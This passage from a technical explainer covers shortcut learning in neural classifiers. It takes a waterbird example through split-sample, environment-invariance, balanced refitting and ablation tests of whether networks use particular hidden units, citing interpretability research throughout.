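Shortcuts can also slow the learning of better features. Once the shortcut units reach their best weights, the network already classifies most examples correctly, so there is less error to learn from. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the gradient for the category-relevant units shrinks to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its usual size, which is 19 per cent when $\lambda = 0.95$. In their experiments, networks gradually forgot a shortcut that agreed with the label about 60 per cent of the time, but retained stronger ones even after learning the defining pattern.

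Networks can rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one, as the experiment with binary digits showed. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied a feature's reliability separately from how easy it was to extract. In one experiment, the label determined the colours of a circle and a square, with some noise. An image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label more reliably. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than birds do, so the same preference may favour units like B.

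Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Refitting the output weights is linear, so it probably adds little bias of its own. The bias is already present in the set of units that training produced.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Some predictive features are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied images that a network misclassifies because of changes too small for a person to notice. Many researchers had treated these adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the input or by statistical fluctuations in the training data. If fluctuations were the cause, a split-sample test would be a good way to find the units responsible.

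Ilyas and colleagues call a feature $f$ useful if it is correlated with the label in the population. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1 and $f$ scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, this means

$$E[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. If such changes can remove or reverse the correlation, the feature is non-robust.

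To test whether non-robust features really predict the label, they built a training set that looks mislabelled.

1. Take an image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say cat.
2. Change the pixels very slightly, so that a standard network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

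Nearly every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified the ordinary test images well, so it must have learned from features that people can't see. In one version, each class had a fixed target class, so the visible features consistently predicted the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are properties of the data, not a result of overfitting to a finite sample.

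A unit that responds to a feature correlated with the label in both halves will pass the split-sample test. In a half of $n$ images, the unit's z-score is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$, or about 6 for a correlation $\rho$ of 0.2 and 1,000 images. Whether the feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the owner wants from the classifier. The feature may predict the label just as well in new photographs from the same source, but an analyst who looks at the images that activate the unit most will probably misdescribe what the unit responds to.

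Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged at the time that this explanation does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that do not directly use non-robust features. These cases don't affect the result that some predictive features are both invisible and real.

### Using replication to confirm a shortcut

Because shortcuts replicate, an analyst can use a split sample to confirm that a suspected shortcut exists in a dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava do this for surface features of text. Their procedure on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, had these steps.

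1. Show examples without their labels to a language model, and ask it for superficial patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run.
2. Repair faulty tests and merge duplicates. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. Divide 5,000 labelled examples into parts of 70 and 30 per cent, with the same proportion of each class.
4. On the larger part, test every pattern against every class, controlling the false discovery rate at 5 per cent. Keep a pattern only if it multiplies the odds of the class by at least 1.5.
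5. Test the surviving patterns again on the smaller part.
6. Group patterns that tend to occur together, and keep the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

The ten patterns included some well-known flaws of the dataset. For example, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labelled as entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. But when Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to film reviews, it found words that express the opinion the label records. The table compares examples from the two datasets, with odds ratios from the smaller part.

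| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 |
| "Superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" | Positive review | 5.3 |
| "Stupid", "terrible" or similar | Negative review | 6.7 |

The genuine opinion words replicate at least as strongly as the shortcuts, so neither replication nor the size of the odds ratio can distinguish the two. The procedure can also discard patterns that occur in more than 90 per cent of a class, on the assumption that they define the class. That rule would not have discarded any of these patterns, because the words in the table occur in less than a quarter of the relevant reviews and the shared-words pattern occurs in 88.5 per cent of entailment pairs.

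Results from preference data are just as ambiguous. In one set of safety questions, refusing a prompt about personal information raised a response's odds of being chosen 161-fold. The refusal could be a superficial habit or the right answer. In another set, responses that mentioned a Harry Potter house had 3.6 times the odds of being chosen, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise specific to one topic. The effect may have replicated because both halves contained related examples.

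### Splitting by environment

A split can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut relates to the label differently in the two parts of the data. The analyst can split the data by environment instead of at random, for example with one nature reserve in each part. The rest of the procedure, including the frozen units and the separate fits, can stay the same.

Suppose the owner collects 1,000 labelled photographs at each of three sites, and half the photographs from each site show waterbirds. At the original site, 95 per cent of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. The second site is a park where each kind is equally common on water and on land. At the third, ducks graze in the fields and landbirds perch along a sea wall, so only 30 per cent of each kind appears on its usual background. To keep the arithmetic simple, let A be a stronger bill detector than before, with an activation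 of 1 or −1 that is correct for 80 per cent of birds at every site. Among birds of the same kind, A's errors are unrelated to the background.

| Data used in the fit | Weight of A (bill) | Weight of B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| Second site | 1.39 | 0 |
| Third site | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| Random half of the original and second sites combined | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| Random half of the original and third sites combined | 1.39 | 0.51 |

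A's weight holds at every site, while B's disappears at the second and reverses at the third. But if the analyst combines the images from all the sites and splits them at random, B gets a moderate positive weight in both halves and passes again. So besides collecting varied data, the analyst has to record which site each image came from and compare the weights site by site.

The rule for agreement has to change too. Suppose 70 per cent of birds at another site appear on their usual background. B's weight there is 0.85, with a z-score of nearly 10, so B still has a large weight of the same sign at both sites. The change shows up only in a test of the difference,

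$$\frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}},$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unit's weights at the two sites and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard errors. Here it gives about 10 for B. For A, the expected value is 0. A small value is good evidence of stability only when the standard errors are small, since two very noisy weights will seldom differ significantly.

### Requiring the same relationship everywhere

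Two older methods turn this idea into a formal requirement. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016, and Arjovsky and colleagues followed with invariant risk minimisation in 2019. Chen and colleagues write the condition behind such methods as

$$P(Y \mid \Phi(X), E = e) = P(Y \mid \Phi(X), E = e') \quad \text{for all environments } e, e',$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label, $E$ the environment and $\Phi(X)$ the features that the classifier uses. In words, an image with given feature values must have the same chance of showing a waterbird at every site.

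Invariant causal prediction tests this condition for every subset of the candidate features and selects only the features that belong to all the subsets that pass. Suppose the set of direct causes of the label satisfies the condition, and each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a subset that satisfies it. Then the set of direct causes passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and whenever it passes, every selected feature is a direct cause.

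The assumption holds only if the environments do not change how the causes determine the label. The method also needs a short list of candidates, because 1,000 units have about $10^{301}$ subsets.

In the bird example, it would select no features. Half the birds are waterbirds at every site, so the empty subset, which contains no features, passes. If the share of waterbirds differs between sites, A fails the condition even though it detects bills equally well at each site. When A is active, the chance of a waterbird is 80 per cent where half the birds are waterbirds, but 50 per cent where only a fifth are.

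This happens because a bird's bill is a consequence of its kind, so the rate at which A is active on each kind of bird stays constant. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, similarly define category-relevant features as those whose distribution within each class is the same in training and test data, while that of a shortcut changes. If class proportions are also the same in every environment, the chance of each label given the feature is constant too. Chen and colleagues likewise require equal class proportions across the groups in their analysis. For the logistic refit in the example, fitting a separate offset at each site is enough, because a change in the share of waterbirds then alters the offset and not A's weight.

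Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which one set of output weights is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $w \circ \Phi$ is the classifier that applies the output weights $w$ to the features. If $\Phi$ contains both A and B, no single $w$ qualifies, because the best weight for B is 2.94 at the original site and 0 at the second. With A alone, a weight of 1.39 is optimal at both.

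The constraint is hard to impose directly, so the usual version replaces it with a penalty. It multiplies the classifier's score by a number $w$, measures the slope of the loss at $w = 1$ in each environment, and adds up the squared slopes. The weights fitted to the first two sites combined, 1.39 for A and 0.97 for B, give a slope of about −0.09 at the original site and 0.09 at the second. Scaling the score up would therefore reduce the loss at the original site, while scaling it down would reduce the loss at the second. The slopes cancel in the combined loss, so ordinary training stops at these weights, but their squares add to the penalty. Using A alone gives a slope of zero at both sites.

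### Shared shortcuts and relevant links that vary

All these methods can expose a shortcut only if it differs between environments. Suppose a second site is added, but both sites use cameras that print the date in a corner, and the waterbird survey always takes place in winter. A unit that responds to the date will still pass.

Researchers have tried to construct environments when they have no record of where the examples came from. One method starts with a classifier that relies on a shortcut and puts the examples that fit the shortcut in one group and the rest in another. Chen and colleagues prove that this can fail when there are two shortcuts. Suppose water and the printed date both predict the label, water more strongly, and are unrelated within each class. Dividing the examples by whether water agrees with the label reverses the link between water and the label from one group to the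 other, but the date agrees with the label equally often in both. A classifier that requires the same relationship in both groups will still use the date.

Using separate datasets as environments may not solve the problem, because the datasets can share the same flaws. Ravuru and Srivastava make this objection to an earlier method that compares datasets to find shortcuts in text. The comparison works only if at least one dataset lacks the shortcut, and they argue that this is rarely true when the datasets were annotated under similar instructions.

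A hidden common cause can also link the shortcut to a relevant feature. Some long-billed species might live only on lakes, so bill shape and water would appear together in photographs from any location. Chen and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory and cite earlier work showing that invariance alone cannot remove the shortcut in one such case.

The test can also make the opposite error, rejecting a unit that tracks the category because its link to the category changes for a legitimate reason. Ducks hide their feet when they swim. Suppose unit D detects webbed feet whenever they are visible, and also fires by mistake on 2 per cent of landbirds. If the feet are visible on 10 per cent of waterbirds at a lake and 90 per cent at a park, D's weight is 1.7 at the lake and 6.1 at the park. With 1,000 images from each site, the test of the difference gives about 9, so it rejects D almost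 as clearly as it rejected B in the example with 70 per cent.

Both units' weights keep their sign but change in size, so the weights alone are not enough to tell that D tracks the bird and B tracks the scenery. The analyst has to find out why each weight changed. D's weight would be stable if the comparison included only photographs in which the feet are visible. No similar restriction on visibility would make B's weight stable, because the water is already in plain view. The analyst therefore needs to investigate further before calling a unit that fails across environments a shortcut.

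### Refitting on balanced groups

An analyst who already suspects a particular shortcut can address it more directly by choosing test images in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Kirichenko and colleagues developed this approach to improve a classifier's predictions. They freeze the hidden units and refit the output weights on equal numbers of held-out examples from every combination of class and shortcut.

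The method grew out of a finding about what networks learn. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of skew, then tested them on birds against plain grey and on the combination of bird and background where their accuracy was lowest.

| Training images on the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
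|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network that had never seen a waterbird on land could identify birds well once the background was removed. It had units that carried the relevant information, but it gave too much weight to other units. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, which probably supplied many of the bird features. Qiu and colleagues report that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the birds at all, in which case no refit can help.

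Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their training data had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to create the missing combination.

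| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Malignant lesions without a patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, performance improved greatly in the rare groups and dropped only slightly elsewhere. For skin lesions, the classifier missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and its overall accuracy fell from 90.1 to 87.4 per cent.

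The bird classifier's owner can apply the same principle to the split-sample test by balancing both halves. B's weight should then be close to zero in each, so B should fail. Balancing discards most of the data, because the 2,000 test images contain only about 50 waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water, which leaves about 200 images. With 100 images in each half, the expected z-score of the original unit A would fall from 3 to about 0.95. To keep 1,000 in each half, the owner would need about 20,000 images from the same source, or would have to look for birds in unusual places.

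Weighting each rare image 19 times as heavily as each common one wastes less data than discarding common images, and gives the 2,000 images an effective sample size of about 380. Both methods require the owner to know the background of every image and to have thought of water as a possible shortcut.

Automatic searches can help with that last requirement. Ravuru and Srivastava used their replicated patterns to define the groups for a refit of BERT on online comments, where mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation are linked to the "toxic" label. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, similar to the 70.1 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups. But the same kind of refit failed on MNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1 to 37.9 per cent. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that shortcuts in MNLI involve all three classes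 in different ways, and that changing only the output weights is not enough to correct them.

The choice of penalty also affected how reliable the refit was. With the original method's L1 penalty, BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI was 52, 72 or 80 per cent, depending on the random seed. The run with the lowest accuracy also had the most sign changes among the weights linked to the replicated patterns. RoBERTa's results were stable across the same three seeds.

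Le and colleagues found that the refit set an average of 65 per cent of output weights to zero for Waterbirds and 96 per cent for skin lesions. Some of those weights may have belonged to irrelevant or near-duplicate units, which an L1 penalty also drops, so the percentages don't show how many units responded to shortcuts. When they inspected individual units, they found some that responded to the lesion, some that responded to the patch, and some that responded to both. One mixed unit responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The refit kept some mixed units because they still helped to predict the label in balanced data.

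A mixed unit is a problem for the split-sample test as well, because it can pass on balanced halves and still respond to the shortcut. Comparing its activations across classes and backgrounds can reveal this. Barsbey and colleagues, who found that training with larger learning rates makes networks rely less on shortcuts, measure how selective each unit is for a class with

$$r\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{m_1 + m_0}.$$

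Here $m_1$ is the unit's average activation in the class where it is most active, $m_0$ is its average activation over the other classes, and $r$ is the share of examples in that most active class that activate the unit at all. Replacing the classes with backgrounds gives the unit's selectivity for the shortcut.

If B's activation is 1 over water and 0 over land, its selectivity for waterbirds is 0.86 on the skewed images, as high as a good bird detector's. On balanced images, B's selectivity for waterbirds drops to 0, while its selectivity for water is 1. A mixed unit would typically score above zero on both measures, even on balanced images.

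## Checking whether the network uses a unit that passes

A unit can pass the split-sample test even if the original network doesn't use it, because the refitted output weights belong to a new classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

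The owner can tell whether the network uses unit $j$ in the last hidden layer by looking at its original output weight, $w_j$. Changing the unit's activation from $h_j(x)$ to $a$ changes the log-odds of "waterbird" by exactly $w_j(a - h_j(x))$. If unit A has a refitted weight of 1.39 but an original weight of 0.02 on the same scale, the network contains the information but hardly uses it.

Units in earlier layers have no direct weights to the class scores. Refitting a classifier on their activations adds a connection that the network lacks, so a large refitted weight is weak evidence that the later layers use the unit. To test whether they do, the analyst has to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the class scores.

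### Measuring relevance by removal

Mozer and Smolensky proposed this approach in 1988. In *Skeletonization*, they gave several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little influence. Its effects may cancel out, the units it feeds may be near their maximum or have small outgoing weights themselves, or its activation may hardly vary. They therefore defined the relevance of unit $i$ as

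$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i},$$

where $E$ is the network's error.

In one experiment, a small network learned a task from four inputs whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input was enough to solve the task, but the learned weights fell in the same order as the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, but removing any of the others barely changed it.

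Removing every unit in turn is slow, but a unit's relevance can also be estimated from the slope of the error as its activation is scaled down. The estimate depends on the error measure. In a network with one hidden unit for a general rule and another for a single exception, squared error gave the exception unit the higher estimate, because the slope of squared error is almost zero on cases the network already gets nearly right. Absolute error gave 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Changes in probability can be similarly misleading, since a fall in the log-odds from 7 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.9 to 99.3 per cent, so it's better to measure the change in the class scores.

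Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared slopes of this kind with fitted weights in four language models. They fitted a line that predicts the model's output from a feature's strength at the end of the prompt, then used it to predict the effect of removing the feature. The fitted line predicted the direction correctly for 17 to 35 per cent of the removals that had any effect, while the slopes of the model's own output did so for 91 to 97 per cent. The fitted line scored below 50 per cent partly because many features were active only earlier in the prompt. For those features it predicted no change, which they counted as wrong.

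In their simplest example, two units are identical and the network uses only the second. A fit on the first unit gives it a weight of 1, but changing that unit has no effect. D and D′ would be such a pair if the later layers used only D′.

### Running the intervention

For the bird classifier, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Set aside labelled images that played no part in training the network or selecting the unit.
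2. Run the unchanged network and record the waterbird score minus the landbird score for each image.
3. Set the unit to zero or to its mean activation and run the network again. Then try scaling its activation by factors such as 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Average the change in the score difference, separately for waterbirds and landbirds.
5. Do the same with 99 random units from the same layer that are active about as often and about as strongly.
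6. Compare the unit's effect with those of the 99 controls.

If the unit is no different from its controls, it has a one in 100 chance of showing the largest effect.

Setting a unit's activation to zero tests something slightly different from setting it to its mean. Suppose a last-layer unit has an original weight of 0.8 and an average activation of 2.5 on waterbirds and 1.5 on landbirds. Setting it to zero lowers the average log-odds of "waterbird" by 2.0 for waterbirds and 1.2 for landbirds. Setting it to its overall mean of 2 lowers them by 0.4 for waterbirds and raises them by 0.4 for landbirds. The gap between the classes shrinks by 0.8 either way, but zeroing also shifts both classes towards "landbird".

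Controls are hard to match. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that predict when two Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They selected features on about 80 per cent of the questions and intervened on the rest. Changing a selected feature in the question or the answer options changed the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. After they adjusted for the size of the intervention, a clear difference remained only for changes in the answer options.

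They also tested features selected by an earlier method, which moved the gap by 1.76 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.237 for random features. But the selected features were typically active on 58 per cent of prompts and the random ones on about 0.1 per cent, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the method had found the right features.

When a property passes the test only for a group of units, the analyst can remove the whole group. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) similarly erases a property from an entire layer and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks. Erasing the same amount of random information should reduce performance less, and adding the property back should restore most of it.

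### A stable ranking can be a poor guide to use

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested seven methods of ranking the internal variables of language models by importance. Each variable comes from one row of a weight matrix, so setting that row to zero silences the variable. For each method, they zeroed the lowest-ranked rows in one test and the highest-ranked rows in another. If a ranking is good, zeroing should do little damage in the first test and a lot in the second.

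They measured damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. They also checked how similar each ranking computed from 8 text samples was to the one computed from 128. The table gives results for an eight-billion-weight Llama model with 30 per cent of the rows set to zero. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both trace the model's output back through its layers.

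| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times activation size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Both tracing methods combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |

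The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at finding rows the model did not need. Ranking by average activation is stable because the average is easy to estimate from a few samples, but it does not measure how later layers use the activation.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to a test of split-half agreement, because the 8 samples were among the 128, so the two rankings shared data, and none of these rankings measures a link to a category. The experiment is a good reason not to infer use from stability, but we can't use it to estimate how many units that pass a split-sample test are unused by the network.

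Zeroing so many rows could also damage a model just by putting it in a state that never occurs in normal use. Eswar and colleagues argue that this general damage cancels when they subtract one perplexity from the other. It would cancel exactly only if it added the same amount to both, which seems unlikely at these extremes. Their better evidence is that random rankings produced a gap near or below zero.

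They then used the same intervention to change one specific behaviour of chat models. In the model where they ran the control, zeroing the rows selected with LRP had a much larger effect than zeroing equal numbers of random rows in the same layers. Zeroing rows selected with integrated gradients also worked, although the top 1 per cent of rows from the two methods overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent. Different sets of rows can therefore produce the change, so finding one does not identify a unique mechanism.

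### A feature that predicts but does not steer

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a predictive feature was also useful for control. A single sparse autoencoder feature in a 27-billion-weight Qwen model distinguished entities the model knew about from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.814. Vicentino then tried to improve the model's judgement about when to decline a question by steering it with this feature. Steering usually means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. In this experiment, steering had no effect on how well refusals matched what the model knew.

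Removing 200 features at once did have an effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets of 200, but it made the answers worse. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct answers fell from 8 per cent to none. The analyst should therefore state beforehand which way the scores should move, as well as checking that the effect exceeds that of random controls.

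The steering result seems to conflict with earlier work. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in a smaller model and reported that they affected whether the model refused to answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced that effect in Gemma 2. With strong steering, the model declined 79 per cent of questions about unknown entities, up from 33 per cent.

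They then changed the feature at only one position. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that steering had produced raised the share by 12 points. The feature can influence the behaviour, but mostly at values it never reached on the questions they examined.

Che and Li also exchanged the feature's natural values between matched questions, copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity ("installing") and doing the reverse ("removing"). The table shows how much of the natural difference in behaviour each exchange accounted for. A direction here is a weighted sum of a whole layer's activations.

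| What they exchanged | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 features for singular and plural verbs, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row shows that the test can detect strong use. The Llama direction is harder to interpret because it can produce the behaviour almost by itself, but the behaviour barely depends on it at that position.

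### When removal hides a unit's role

Redundancy can produce the Llama pattern. If D and D′ are in an early layer and a later unit raises the waterbird score, the result of an intervention depends on how the later unit combines D and D′.

| Later unit responds to | Switch off D | Switch off both | Switch on D alone for a landbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either D or D′ | No change | Score falls | Score rises |
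| Only D and D′ together | Score falls | Score falls | No change |

Removing D alone would therefore not reveal its role in the first case, as may have happened with the hallucination neurons. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that inserting one component's activation can flip a decision that does not flip when any single component is removed.

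Removing one part of a network can also change how much other parts contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers, but it was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation, at least for the true-or-false task they studied. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an important unit's signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later unit $r$ closely followed a straight line,

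$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, unit $r$ already counteracts the important unit in the intact network, and does so less when the important unit's signal is weakened. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A single removal cannot distinguish this steady response from a backup that switches on, so it helps to scale a unit by several factors.

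No later unit can compensate for the removal of a unit in the last hidden layer, so removing D lowers the waterbird score by exactly D's contribution. D′ may still keep the prediction the same, in which case counting changed predictions would miss the drop in score. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing single features of an aircraft classifier changed some scores slightly but never flipped a prediction.

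### When the intervention creates its own effect

An intervention can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Suppose D and D′ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. If both are at 2 for some photograph and the analyst sets D to its mean, the difference goes from 0 to 2, or about 14 standard deviations. A later unit sensitive to this difference could change the class scores for a reason unrelated to webbed feet.

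*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing single activations will eventually create unnatural combinations for almost any shape of natural data, even when every replacement value is natural. This is harmless if the departure from natural data does not affect the later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common this is in practice. Copying the values of D and D′ together from another photograph reduces the risk.

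Changing a unit in the wrong direction can show no effect even if the network uses the unit. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an intervention with the wrong sign pushed an output below zero, where the network cuts it off, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Scaling a unit both up and down guards against this.

### A shortcut can pass the intervention test

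Suppose the network's output weights for A and B are 1.39 and 2.94, the values from the fit at the original site. A is 1 or −1 and correct for 80 per cent of birds, and B is 1 over water and −1 over land. Setting A to its mean of 0 lowers the log-odds of "waterbird" by 1.39 if A was 1 and raises them by 1.39 if A was −1. Setting B to its mean of 0 lowers them by 2.94 over water and raises them by 2.94 over land.

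| Unit set to its mean | Waterbirds over water | Waterbirds over land |
|---|---|---|
| A (bill) | −0.83 on average | −0.83 on average |
| B (water) | −2.94 | +2.94 |

Since 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water, the average change for B is −2.65, more than three times the change for A. B passes the intervention test more easily than A because the network depends on B.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The researchers found 67 features that affected its decisions and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, many because they tracked gender. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent in the worst of the four combinations of profession and gender.

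Reporting the effect separately for each group can reveal a shortcut, as the columns for B show. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), removing a group's two most influential units changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in rare groups, while removing three changed it by at most about 2 points in common groups.

This requires knowing the background of each image. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses the network's mistakes instead. For each class, it subtracts a unit's median activation on correctly classified examples from its median on misclassified ones, and treats a positive result as a sign of a shortcut. With the weights above, B decides every prediction, so among landbirds the network misclassifies exactly those that appear over water. B's median is 1 for these landbirds and −1 for the rest, a difference of 2, while A's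 difference is 0. But if A, the bill detector, had the larger weight, its errors would cause the network's mistakes, and the same measure would flag A instead.
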